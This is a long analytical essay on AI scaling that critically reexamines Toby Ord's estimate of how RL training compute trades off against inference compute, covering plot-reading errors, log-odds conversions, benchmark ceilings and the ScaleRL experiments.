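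Still, this is probably the best case for the opposing view. The commenter only needs to show that RL makes each step more reliable, not that it creates abilities from nothing, because on a long enough task the older model will need more attempts than anybody can pay for. Epoch AI likewise accepts Ord's comparison for tasks that a model can already solve with more inference, but adds that scaling RL has let models solve other tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't solve with any amount of inference.

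### Skills that only RL can teach

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that comparing slopes misses some of RL's benefits. Developers build RL environments, which are practice settings with automatic scoring, for particular kinds of work. The commenter argued that models can learn things there that they can't learn from ordinary text. Even if spending only 5% of a very large budget on RL were best for abilities that both kinds of training improve, a developer might still spend 70% on RL, because the skills that only RL can teach could matter more. These percentages are illustrative.

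Ord replied that even if companies keep doing RL, it won't by itself add much to benchmark performance. The commenter answered that further general improvement may not be essential, because RL might give an AI enough specialised skills to prepare its own training data and RL environments for new jobs. The AI could then adapt to each job as needed. This is speculation, but it shows why average benchmark scores may be the wrong measure of RL's value to a developer with a particular job in mind.

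Working with very long texts could be one of these skills. The commenter estimated that typical chains of thought in late 2025 ran to 20,000 to 50,000 tokens, although some models already accepted a million. Pre-training alone doesn't teach models to use such lengths well, but RL might. That would extend the useful part of the inference curve by a factor of 20 to 50.

In a later forum comment, Ord suggests that this extension might end at the limit of what a model can take into account at once. For a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, that limit is a million tokens, well beyond where published inference curves stop. Past the limit, the system has to replace its earlier work with a summary. Ord guesses that the curve would then become somewhat less steep, and that running many copies in parallel might become competitive with longer thinking.

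It is also uncertain how far skills learned in RL carry over to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics always improved models' performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks, after training on the same problems, either Qwen or Gemma improved while the other got worse. The BoxNet result shows that a model can improve on a task without practising it, but developers apparently can't count on this.

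### Paying for the higher plateau

In his reply, Ord accepts much of the opening comment. He agrees that RL makes more inference scaling possible and says most of RL's benefit comes from this. Because longer answers cost money at every use, he doesn't see RL as an alternative to a future in which each use costs 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much. In the abstract of his preprint, he predicts that most further gains from RL will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

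The invented models show how both this and the plateau argument can be true. The older model reaches its maximum of 60% with about 22 units of inference. The newer one scores 75% with the same 22 units and needs about 68 to reach 90%. Half of the 30-point improvement therefore takes no extra inference compute per answer, while getting the other half takes 3.2 times as much compute per answer.

Ord overstates his case when he says he has "delivered clear evidence" against the two views that prompted his essay. One is Dan Hendrycks's view, as Ord reports it, that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Ord's own slopes imply that ten times more RL adds 15 points on AIME at a fixed budget, which many users would call much better. His evidence against this view is stronger for the first step from base model to reasoning model, where he found boosts of only 4 to 9 points.

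Josh You thinks, again according to Ord, that token budgets have risen once and that further gains will come from scaling RL. This is partly a forecast, so the slopes for o1 and o3 can't refute it. It has some support for tasks of a given difficulty. GPT-5 needs fewer tokens than o3 for the same score, and Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 more concise than its predecessor. The forecast is less convincing for harder tasks. Epoch AI, You's own organisation, observes that harder tasks often inherently require more steps, and that scaling RL doesn't seem to fit more steps into a single forward pass (the run of the network that produces one token). Models are getting better at reasoning within a single pass, but Epoch AI doesn't think RL is the cause.

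The first commenter found Ord's clarified position "very reasonable" and thought most people would already agree with it, but disagrees with him about what happens next. The commenter expects the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much benefit as the last three, largely by making even longer thinking useful, and expects users to pay more for the longer tasks this makes possible. Ord took the point about longer thinking as agreement with his view, but he doubts that most users will pay.

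## How much the o1 and o3 plots can show

Ord read his slopes off a few published figures, and OpenAI has explained very little about how it made those figures. His 10,000-fold estimate could be wrong because he misread the plotted points or because they measure something slightly different from what he needs. Most of the forum debate took the slopes as given and argued about what follows from them.

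### The o1 plot with numbers

In October Ord had to judge the width of the o1 panels by eye, and an error would have changed his results a lot. If the left panel had covered 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of two, the RL slope would have been 13.2 points per order of magnitude instead of 16.5, and going from 20% to 80% would have taken about 35,000 times as much RL compute.

The version of the figure in Ord's preprint has tick marks and relative compute values, which rule this out. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but the only OpenAI items from that year in his reference list are the launch posts for o3 and GPT-5. The more likely source is OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025), which has a similar figure showing the gains in competition mathematics from more RL training and more test-time compute.

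The labels still don't give absolute amounts of compute, but Ord's slopes don't depend on them. The missing settings are a bigger problem. OpenAI has not explained, in that paper or in the o1 launch post, which AIME exams it used for the plots or how many answers it averaged for each problem. Readers also don't know whether the dots on the left are snapshots of one training run or the results of several, or whether OpenAI left some dots out. As Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures the training compute of its reasoning models.

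If the dots are snapshots of a single run, they show what happens when the same training continues for longer. A developer planning a run 100 times as large would probably also collect more problems to train on and adjust the settings, so the left panel may understate how much RL can improve performance. If OpenAI picked its best-looking results for the launch, both lines may be steeper than usual, and nobody outside the company can tell how that would affect the ratio of their slopes.

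OpenAI's published scores also suggest that the two panels don't end with the same model under the same conditions. In its launch post, OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME and says it used the maximum test-time compute setting unless otherwise specified. Ord reads the left panel as ending at about 66% and the right panel at about 80%. On his inference slope, o1 would score 66% with roughly half the inference compute used for the official score, and 80% with about 1.5 times as much. Neither Ord nor OpenAI makes this comparison. Different exam papers or different versions of o1 could also explain the mismatch.

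### Errors in reading the slopes

Ord's readings of 16.5 and 15.5 points per order of magnitude both imply that going from 20% to 80% would take somewhat less than 10,000 times as much RL compute. The table shows the factor for each reading. The last two columns show the factor if Ord misread both ends of the line by 3 points in opposite directions, so that the true rise is 6 points larger or smaller.

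| Plot | Ord's reading | RL compute for the climb | If the true rise is 6 points larger | If the true rise is 6 points smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left o1 panel | 33% to 66% over a factor of 100 | 4,300-fold | 1,200-fold | 28,000-fold |
| o3 launch plot | 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000 | 7,400-fold | 3,400-fold | 19,000-fold |

The o3 plot is less sensitive to the same error because it spans four orders of magnitude instead of two. Ord's 10,000 is inside both ranges, so it is a reasonable round number, but readers can't distinguish it from 2,000 or 20,000 using the left o1 panel alone.

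An error of 3 points is not especially large for the AIME. The exam has two versions each year, with 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 points if OpenAI used both. The score also depends on luck in the model's attempts. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), a report on a mathematics model with 32 billion parameters, gives scores averaged over 32 answers to each problem. Averaging over that many answers keeps the standard error from luck to at most 1.6 points, but it could be as high as 9 points with one answer per problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its own practice is closer to 32 answers or to one. A line fitted through all the dots would depend less on the two at the ends, but Ord doesn't report such a fit.

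The inference slope has the same kind of error. If the true rise is between 54 and 66 points in the right panel and between 27 and 39 in the left, then 100 times more inference compute gives the same improvement as 590 to 77,000 times more RL compute. These are the extremes, and most combinations of errors would give a figure closer to the middle. But the errors become much larger in Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized jump, where the ratio of the slopes is in the exponent. With the same extremes, his million-fold increase could be anywhere from 14,000-fold to 21 million-fold.

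The direction of Ord's result is much safer than its size. Even the steepest RL line in this range, at 19.5 points per order of magnitude, is clearly shallower than the flattest inference line, at 27. For the slopes to be equal, Ord would have to have misread the rise in the left panel by 27 points. He can't have done that by eye. (All of this uses accuracy in percentage points, and slopes in log-odds come out differently.)

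### Longer answers in the training panel

Ord's rule describes the effect of more RL training when the model writes the same number of tokens. The left panel measures this effect only if the answers stayed about the same length throughout training. If they got longer, some of the gain Ord credits to RL came from longer thinking.

o1's answers probably did get longer during RL training. R1-Zero's answers grew about 18-fold during its training. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* found that RL made its model's answers substantially longer on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and that accuracy improved most on questions that required long reasoning. It used offline RL, which trains on answers collected in advance, so its results may not carry over to o1. Unless OpenAI limited answer length when it tested the snapshots, each snapshot would have written answers as long as it had learned to write by that point in training.

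Suppose that the average answer in the last snapshot was L times as long as in the first. On Ord's inference slope, the extra length would account for

30 × log₁₀ L

of the 33 points in the left panel. Only the rest would be due to RL at a fixed length.

| Growth in answer length | Points from longer answers | RL slope at a fixed length | RL compute for the climb from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
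| None | 0 | 16.5 | 4,300-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 5 | 13.9 | 21,000-fold |
| 2-fold | 9 | 12.0 | 100,000-fold |
| 3-fold | 14 | 9.3 | 2.6 million-fold |

This calculation, which isn't Ord's, assumes the inference slope was the same throughout training, so it probably exaggerates the effect if the early snapshots couldn't make good use of longer answers. Even so, a modest increase in length changes the result more than any plausible error in reading the dots. If answers became ten times as long, RL at a fixed length would contribute only 3 of the 33 points.

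Longer answers would therefore strengthen Ord's claim that RL does little at a fixed token budget, although they would make his 10,000-fold figure too low. A developer who trains with 100 times more RL compute, and pays for whatever length the model then uses, still gets 33 points. The left panel may show that combined gain accurately, but Ord can't treat all 33 points as a gain at constant inference cost.

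A token limit would have the opposite effect. If OpenAI held every snapshot to the same limit, it would have cut off some of the later snapshots' answers. The slope would then be closer to what Ord wants to measure, but it would understate what RL can do for a model that is free to write more.

The o3 plot is harder to interpret because OpenAI increased inference-time reasoning tenfold along with training compute. On Ord's slopes, ten times more inference should add 30 points by itself, about twice the gain per order of magnitude in the o3 plot. So either the o3 dots don't include the full increase in inference, or extra inference helped much less at such high scores. If the dots include any of that increase, RL itself contributed less to the final gains than the plot suggests.

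RL also changes what a model does with its tokens, which makes the contributions of RL and inference compute hard to separate even in principle. OpenAI reports in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* that o3 often writes a simple but slow program for a difficult problem and compares its output with a faster program's. o3 learned this strategy through RL without anyone designing it by hand, but the strategy only works if the model has enough tokens to write and run both programs.

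### How OpenAI varied thinking time

The right panel gives just as little detail. A developer can easily decide how long to train a model, but in 2024 it was not obvious how OpenAI could make a finished model think for ten times as long. Shortly after the launch, Nathan Lambert, who writes about language-model training, guessed in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that the model generated several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them, and that OpenAI varied the number of candidates to produce the plot.

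About three months later he argued the opposite case in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, which explored the possibility that o1 simply writes one long chain of thought. He described two ways OpenAI could have made the plot with such a model. It could have controlled the length directly, for example by setting a limit in the prompt, or it could have sampled many answers to every problem, grouped them by length and calculated each group's accuracy.

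These methods would give different slopes. If OpenAI varied the number of candidates, the right panel measures the return to searching among alternatives, and Ord's conversion into tokens per chain of thought may not hold. If it sorted the answers by length, the groups with the longest answers would tend to contain more hard problems, because models usually write more on those. That would lower the accuracy of those groups and flatten the line, so the true return to longer thinking would be higher than Ord's figure. Lambert's version reduces this bias by requiring enough answers from every problem, but it can't fully remove it, since even on one problem the longest answers may be those where the model got stuck. Controlling the length directly would be closest to what Ord assumes.

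Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when he measured against a token count, which makes it less likely that the slope of 30 points per order of magnitude is an artifact of OpenAI's method.

The return to inference could also be higher if developers combined longer thinking with other methods. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out approaches such as best-of-n sampling, or picking the best of several answers. But in OpenAI's own figures for o1, taking the majority vote among 64 answers added only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, and ranking 1,000 answers added about 6. However, both methods started from a high score, where further gains are difficult, so they might do better on problems that o1 usually fails.

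### What the model comparisons add

Ord's comparison of o1 with o3 treats a chart of costs as a chart of tokens, but o3's tokens were a bit cheaper than o1's, as the software developer Simon Willison noted when o3 came out. If an o3 token cost two thirds as much as an o1 token and the chart used those prices, a threefold difference in cost would be only a twofold difference in tokens.

Willison also noted that o3's training data ran to the end of May 2024, whereas o1's ended in late 2023. OpenAI kept updating the data during o3's development. The version of o3 it tested on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, was later and had newer training data than the version it had tested on other programming problems. Newer data and cheaper tokens, like a better base model, would make the extra RL look more effective than it was, so correcting for them would widen the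 gap Ord describes.

Ord used his own rule to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but the threefold saving in tokens is also compatible with very different amounts. If GPT-5 had three times as much RL compute as o3, RL would be as effective as inference per order of magnitude. With ten times as much, it would be half as effective, and with 100 times as much, a quarter as effective. GPT-5 can't be used to choose between these possibilities until OpenAI discloses how much RL compute it had.

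The pieces of evidence also overlap. Three of the four orders of magnitude in the o3 plot are o1's training, which is probably at least partly the same training as in the left o1 panel. The comparison of o1 with o3 uses the same two models. The close agreement between 16.5 and 15.5 points therefore shows that Ord read the plots consistently and that o3 did not depart much from o1's trend. It is much weaker evidence that another company, or OpenAI with a different training method, would get the same slope.

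OpenAI has published one comparison that hints at a higher return outside mathematics. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. If that version already had ten times o1's RL compute, the gain would be 22.8 points per order of magnitude, well above either AIME figure. But OpenAI attributes the gain only to "significantly greater compute resources" and doesn't report how much inference compute each model used. Ord's ratio also requires an inference slope for the same models on the same benchmark. The result is a reason not to assume that 15 or 16 points is typical of RL, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

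### Epoch AI's objection and the missing audit

In February 2026, Epoch AI called Ord's observation interesting but said it was hard to draw strong conclusions from it, because the plots had few data points and were missing axis numbers, and because scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. It advised readers to treat the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt".

The labelled figure resolves the complaint about the axes, at least for the o1 panels. The small number of dots is a good reason to distrust the exact factor, but not the finding that the RL line is shallower. The undisclosed details are the strongest part of the objection, though they don't clearly point to a smaller gap. Longer answers during training, newer data and less compute per token would mean that RL did less at a fixed token budget than Ord's readings imply. A token limit or a poorly designed training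 run would mean that RL can do more than they imply.

Someone could at least reduce the reading error by carefully measuring every dot in the labelled figure, fitting both lines and reporting the uncertainty in their ratio. In April 2026 the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, was considering commissioning an evaluation of Ord's essay. Its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) noted that no independent quantitative audit of his calculations existed, and none seems to have appeared since.

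The comments under the LessWrong copy of Ord's essay include several reviews written by language models, one of which gave it 68 points out of 100. These reviews discuss Ord's reasoning but add no new measurements of the plots, so they are not evidence about the slopes. Even a good audit would not resolve the largest uncertainty, which is how long o1's answers were at each stage of training. Those lengths can't be recovered from the figure, so OpenAI would have to publish them.

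## How accuracy scores and benchmark ceilings affect the slopes

Even if Ord read every dot correctly, his slopes do not measure ability on a consistent scale, because he calculated both in percentage points. A 10-point gain from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while a 10-point gain from 89% to 99% removes almost all of them, leaving one failure per 100 problems instead of 11.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a success rate p, reflect this difference. The first improvement raises the log-odds by 0.41 and the second by 2.50, about six times as much. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a model near 100% can still show a large gain. If RL looked weak only because its scores were near the benchmark's ceiling, Ord's gap should shrink on this scale.

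### Ord's slopes in log-odds

The table converts Ord's readings, which he gives only as percentages. The last column shows the factor by which ten times more compute multiplies the odds of solving a problem.

| Plot | Rise in score | Increase in compute | Log-odds per order of magnitude | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, right o1 panel | 20% to 80% | 100-fold | 1.39 | 4.0 |
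| RL, left o1 panel | 33% to 66% | 100-fold | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| RL, o3 launch plot | 26% to 88% | 10,000-fold | 0.76 | 2.1 |

The inference slope is still 2.0 times as steep as the RL slope based on the o1 panel, and 1.8 times as steep based on the o3 plot. At the o1 rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 11,000 times more RL compute, up from 4,300 when measured in percentage points, because the left panel covers only the middle of the S-curve, where points are easiest to gain. At the o3 rate, it would take about 4,500 times more, down from 7,400, because that plot reaches 88%, where points are harder to gain.

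So with the changed metric, scaling up RL still improves performance less than scaling up inference on these data. Ord's estimate of the RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump also changes little, from a million-fold increase to 1.2 million-fold with the o1 ratio or 300,000-fold with the o3 ratio. The conversion can't correct for answers that got longer during training, or show how far RL raises the plateau.

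Converting scores to log-odds makes more difference to Ord's estimate that 92% of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME came from extra tokens, because the scores there started close to zero. If the base model scored 5%, for example, RL raised the score to 9% and longer thinking then raised it to 54%. In log-odds these gains are 0.63 and 2.47, so extra tokens account for 80% of the total gain instead of 92%.

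### Comparisons that need no unit of ability

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that log-odds don't solve the deeper problem, which is that a higher score is some evidence that a model is better at mathematics but doesn't measure how much better. Ability could be any increasing function of the score, and log-odds are only one such function.

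This objection mostly doesn't affect Ord's exchange rate, because the rate can be found by comparing amounts of compute at equal scores. In the left o1 panel, going from 33% to 66% took 100 times more RL compute. In the right panel, the same increase took 10 to 13 times more inference compute, depending on whether one interpolates linearly between Ord's endpoints in log-odds or in percentage points. Stretching the vertical axis would move the 33% and 66% marks in both panels together, so these multiples wouldn't change. Nor would the roughly threefold gap in tokens between o1 and o3. Ord preferred such horizontal comparisons in his Forethought essay because the horizontal scale of these charts is easier to interpret than the vertical one.

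Claims about whether returns are good or bad in themselves depend much more on how performance is measured. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, an earlier essay by Ord, argues that pre-training has extremely poor returns because small improvements in predicting text require enormous increases in resources. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks what better returns would look like. Prediction error can't fall to zero, since text contains typos and random numbers no model could predict. Some predictions also inherently take a lot of computation. If a text gives a large number and then its prime factors, predicting the factors requires factoring the number. Manheim adds that benchmarks keep saturating and that intelligence has no natural scale, and he wonders whether the paradox has any content.

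*Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* argues that the logarithm of effective training compute corresponds well to IQ, with the human range of about 45 points either side of the average spanning nearly two orders of magnitude. On that scale, each doubling of compute would add the same amount of intelligence, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis would be the normal pattern and the paradox would largely disappear.

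Manheim's critique, which The Unjournal lists among the developments since Ord's RL essay, weakens Ord's remark in a discussion thread with Tremlett that all kinds of compute scaling are "quite inefficient on most standard metrics". But it does little to weaken the comparison of RL with inference, because a better result is easy to describe there. The RL line could have been as steep as the inference line.

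### False differences near the ceiling

A benchmark's ceiling can make two equally effective kinds of compute show different slopes if their lines cover different parts of the S-curve. Suppose that ten times more of either kind of compute multiplies the odds of success by four. Scaling inference would then raise a model that starts at 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points, while scaling RL would raise a model that starts at 90% to 97.3%, a gain of 7.3 points. RL would look about a quarter as effective, although both multiply the odds by four. Ord's method would imply that each order of magnitude of inference is worth about four of RL.

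Ord's o1 comparison avoids most of this problem because both panels are centred near 50%. The problem is more serious for the o3 plot, because an S-curve should already be flattening near 88%. If the line stays straight there, as Ord reads it, RL was becoming more effective.

If the score rises in a straight line from 26% to 88%, it is about 72.5% where o3's extra order of magnitude of RL compute begins. The rise from there to 88% is 1.02 in log-odds, compared with an average of 0.67 for each of the three earlier orders of magnitude. By this calculation, o3's RL was about 1.5 times as effective as o1's, and inference was only 1.4 times as effective as o3's RL.

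That is the most favourable reading for RL that log-odds can give here, but it depends heavily on the last score. If one problem in 30 had gone differently, the final step would be worth anywhere from 0.74, close to o1's rate, to 1.38, the same as inference. Newer training data and a larger inference budget may also have contributed to o3's score.

Using log-odds also means assuming that the curve levels off at 100%. If every AIME curve levelled off at 90%, a score of 88% would be nearly as high as a model could get. Adjusting the formula for this ceiling lowers the ratio from the o3 plot to 1.4 but raises the ratio from the o1 panels to 2.1.

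On a saturated benchmark, the difference in scores between scaling RL compute and scaling inference compute almost disappears. The o1 slopes imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds of a correct answer, while a tenfold increase in inference compute quadruples them. A model that starts at 50% would reach 67% with RL or 80% with inference, a difference of four problems in 30. A model that starts at 90% would reach 94.7% or 97.3%, a difference of less than one problem. A developer who tests such a model only on AIME could easily conclude that both kinds of scaling have stopped working, or that they work equally well.

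Factors other than the ceiling can also flatten a line near the top. In the ARC-AGI results from Ord's Forethought essay, an early version of o3 scored 76% on its low setting and 88% with roughly 100 times more inference compute. That is 6 points per order of magnitude, a fifth of the slope Ord considers typical. In log-odds, the slope is about 0.42, less than a third of the 1.39 from the o1 panel. The ceiling therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The rest could come from a lower plateau or from how OpenAI used the extra compute.

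### Problems of uneven difficulty

Converting an exam score to log-odds works best if the problems are about equally hard for the model. Suppose a model solves every problem half the time, and more compute doubles its odds on each one. Its score rises from 50% to 67%. Now suppose it solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its score is again 50%, but doubling its odds on every problem raises the score only to 50.7%, because the easy problems have almost no room for improvement and the hard ones are still nearly impossible.

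An exam can therefore produce an accuracy curve that is steep where many problems have similar difficulty and flat where few do. If the RL plot covered a flat part and the inference plot a steep part, the exam's mix of difficulties alone could make their slopes differ. Ord's o1 panels both cover accuracies between 33% and 66%, which limits this problem if OpenAI used the same exam for both.

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern tests of human ability, includes a term for how sharply a test separates stronger from weaker candidates. If C is a model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α this sharpness, or discrimination, then

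log-odds = α(C − D)

Suppose each order of magnitude of RL compute adds r to a model's ability, and each order of magnitude of inference compute adds i. The slopes on the benchmark are then αr and αi, where α depends on the benchmark. If both kinds of compute improve the same ability, α cancels out, and the ratio of the inference slope to the RL slope is i/r.

The α values don't necessarily cancel when the RL slope comes from the o3 plot and the inference slope from the o1 panel, because the two plots use different versions of AIME. A harder set of problems would only shift the line sideways, but a set with a different α would change its slope. If the o3 plot's problems were 20% less discriminating than the o1 panel's, the corrected ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.8, and if they were 20% more discriminating, it would be 2.2. The comparison within the o1 figure is therefore the better guide,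 although it covers fewer orders of magnitude.

### Thirty problems a year

Even if OpenAI averaged away the luck in the model's attempts, a year's 30 AIME problems are a small sample, and the score doesn't show how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. If the 30 problems are a random sample of what the examiners might have set, the standard error of a score p can be as high as

√(p(1−p)/30)

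This is 9 percentage points at a score of 50% and 7 points at 80%, however many answers the tester collects.

If every dot in a panel uses the same problems, the slopes are more reliable than the individual scores, because an unusually hard exam lowers all the dots. The remaining error comes from chance variation in how much the model improves on each problem. If, for illustration, these improvements have a standard deviation of 30 points, their average over 30 problems has a standard error of 5.5 points. The scores in the o1 panels rise by 60 and 33 points, so the 95% range for the slope ratio would be about 1.1 to 2.5.

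The range treats the errors in the two panels as independent. It is probably narrower if both panels use the same problems, since both kinds of compute may help on the same ones. If OpenAI used a single exam of 15 problems, the range would be wider and would include equal slopes. This uncertainty doesn't affect the results on the problems OpenAI tested, but it makes 30 problems weak evidence for a rule about mathematics, let alone about AI capabilities in general.

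### Scales without a fixed ceiling

Two existing measures avoid the ceiling of a single exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the item-response formula above to many benchmarks together, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. When a model approaches 100% on one benchmark, its results on harder ones can still distinguish it from other models. METR's time horizon does something similar with task length, measured as the time a person would need for the task. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between the logarithms of its horizon, h, and the task length, and is 50% when the two are equal.

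The same progress looks much more impressive on METR's scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* calculates that each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in score become exponential growth in task length. But changing the scale wouldn't by itself help RL catch up with inference. If ten times more inference compute made the horizon four times as long, ten times more RL compute, at half the slope, would still only double it.

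Both measures also have weaknesses. The essay points out that the time horizons of the strongest models are already very uncertain because they are near the top of METR's range. Epoch AI's index has only about 50 benchmarks for about 200 models, and most models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. The distances between models on the index also depend on the assumption that all benchmarks have the same S-shape and differ only in position and steepness.

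Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, says the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 was probably due to test-time scaling, chiefly through long chains of thought that models learned by RL. The essay on the y-axis suggests that part of the acceleration may be an artefact. Benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as discriminating as earlier ones and focus more on reasoning, so the same improvement in a model could produce a larger rise in the index. Tillman also credits RL and longer thinking together and doesn't compare their slopes.

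As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published that comparison on either scale. Ord has examined how task length changes with inference spending, and in a later post he asks whether AI gains as much from ten times more tokens as people do from ten times more time. He doesn't vary the amount of RL training in either. To make the comparison, a developer would have to save copies of a model at several stages of RL training and run each with several token budgets, on enough tasks that even the best copy still failed many.

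## Whether later RL training scales better than o1's did

Ord took his slopes from models that OpenAI trained in 2024 and early 2025. If developers have since learned to get more from each order of magnitude of RL compute, his exchange rate is out of date even if he read the plots correctly. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that this has probably happened. RL was a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3, so OpenAI could get good returns without using RL compute efficiently. Epoch AI thinks that algorithms have since improved considerably, largely because developers have better and more varied tasks and environments, and that this probably made the RL slope steeper.

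This is plausible, but it is an inference from OpenAI's incentives, not a measurement of its models. Epoch AI also notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying RL to new areas rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding. The AIME slope that Ord measured may therefore have improved less than RL in general.

Epoch AI's one measured example is a study of published RL recipes in which ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope also doubled, the RL slope in the left o1 panel would rise from 16.5 to 33 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which would close Ord's gap with inference, whose slope is 30. Going from 20% to 80% would then take about 66 times as much RL compute instead of 4,300 times. Epoch AI doesn't make this calculation, and it warns that the experiments used much less compute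 than o1 and o3.

### The ScaleRL experiments

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues did mostly at Meta, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They wanted to know which recipes would still work well in a large run, and whether they could predict this from a small one.

Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate written-out reasoning. They trained it by RL on 53,000 mathematics problems, normally with 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set, again with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average success rate.

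The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. DeepSeek used the same number of GPU-hours for R1-Zero, but on older chips.

Khatri and colleagues describe the held-out score R after C GPU-hours with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling, which the run's score approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀. The exponent B determines how steeply the score rises. At any point in the run, the gain so far divided by the gain still to come equals (C/C_mid)^B, so ten times more compute multiplies this ratio by 10^B.

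The ceiling for the standard ScaleRL run was 61%, so training the same model for longer on the same problems with the same recipe would never get it to solve the other 39%.

They tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and predicting the second half. The prediction closely matched the result. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually reach 100%, but the actual curve was levelling off near 65%.

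### How steep the curve gets

The slope on a logarithmic axis follows from the formula. If x is log₁₀ C and f is the share of the total gain made so far, then

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_mid))), with k = B·ln(10)

This is the logistic curve again, so the score rises by (A − R₀)·k·f(1 − f) per order of magnitude. The steepest slope, at f = ½, is

(A − R₀)·B·ln(10)/4

and the run reaches it at C_mid.

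For the standard ScaleRL run, the fitted values are A = 0.61, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The steepest slope is then about 1.1 times the total gain per order of magnitude. To convert this into points, suppose that the model solved 30% of the held-out problems before RL, which is an assumption for illustration. The total gain is then 31 points, and the slope changes during the run as follows. (The table is calculated from the fitted values and isn't in the study.)

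| GPU-hours | Score | Share of total gain | Slope at this point (points per order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,542 | 45.5% | 50% | 34 |
| 8,000 | 57.9% | 90% | 12 |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 97% | 4 |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The standard run stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours, so the last row is an extrapolation. At its steepest, the curve rises twice as fast as o1's RL line and slightly faster than o1's inference line. But it makes the middle 80% of its gain within one order of magnitude of compute, while OpenAI's o3 launch plot rises fairly steadily over four orders of magnitude.

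The most likely reason for this difference is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, while OpenAI may have added problems or changed its recipe between o1's first point and o3's last. If it did, OpenAI's data would trace a series of short, steep curves instead of one. Either way, ScaleRL's slope can't simply replace the RL slope in Ord's comparison.

### ScaleRL's advantage over GRPO

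The steepest slope is proportional to A − R₀ and to B, so a recipe can double it by raising the ceiling, the exponent or both. In the study, a baseline resembling GRPO had a ceiling of 52%, and one technical fix raised it to 61%. If the model starts at 30% and B stays the same, that fix multiplies the steepest slope by 1.4.

In a separate comparison, Khatri and colleagues changed only the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's parameters. B was 1.77 with the loss from DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and 2.01 with CISPO, the loss used in ScaleRL, a further increase by a factor of 1.14. Together, the two changes would make the slope about 1.6 times as steep, though this figure depends on the assumed starting score.

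The GRPO run also became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when the model was exceeding the length limit too often. The comparison Epoch AI cites is between a sound recipe and one that failed partway. It shows that a poor recipe can greatly reduce a developer's gains from training, but OpenAI has never disclosed which algorithm it used for o1. If o1's recipe was already closer to ScaleRL than to GRPO, later developers had much less to gain than this comparison suggests.

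### What raised the ceiling

The fix that raised the baseline's ceiling from 52% to 61% was higher numerical precision. In a large RL run, some chips generate the answers while others calculate updates to the model. The two groups use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm relies on the ratio of these probabilities, and small errors in it can spoil the update. Khatri and colleagues reduced the errors by using 32-bit numbers (FP32) for the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

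Changing the loss function from DAPO's to CISPO also raised the ceiling substantially in the first round of tests. Most other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included changes to how the algorithm averages over answers and scales rewards, and to whether it penalises long answers. The largest gain in efficiency came from letting the chips that generate answers run continuously instead of waiting for the chips that train the model.

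Changes that raise the ceiling can't always be separated cleanly from changes that improve efficiency. After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues undid them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Almost all of these variants reached the same ceiling to within the 2-point margin of error, and differed mainly in efficiency. Even removing the FP32 fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix did help a larger one. Several of the changes apparently solve the same problem, unstable training, so combining them helps less than the sum of their separate benefits.

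This limits how much improvement Epoch AI can expect from better algorithms. A developer can raise the ceiling of an unstable recipe a lot by fixing it, but only once. In these experiments, raising the ceiling of a recipe that already worked took more resources.

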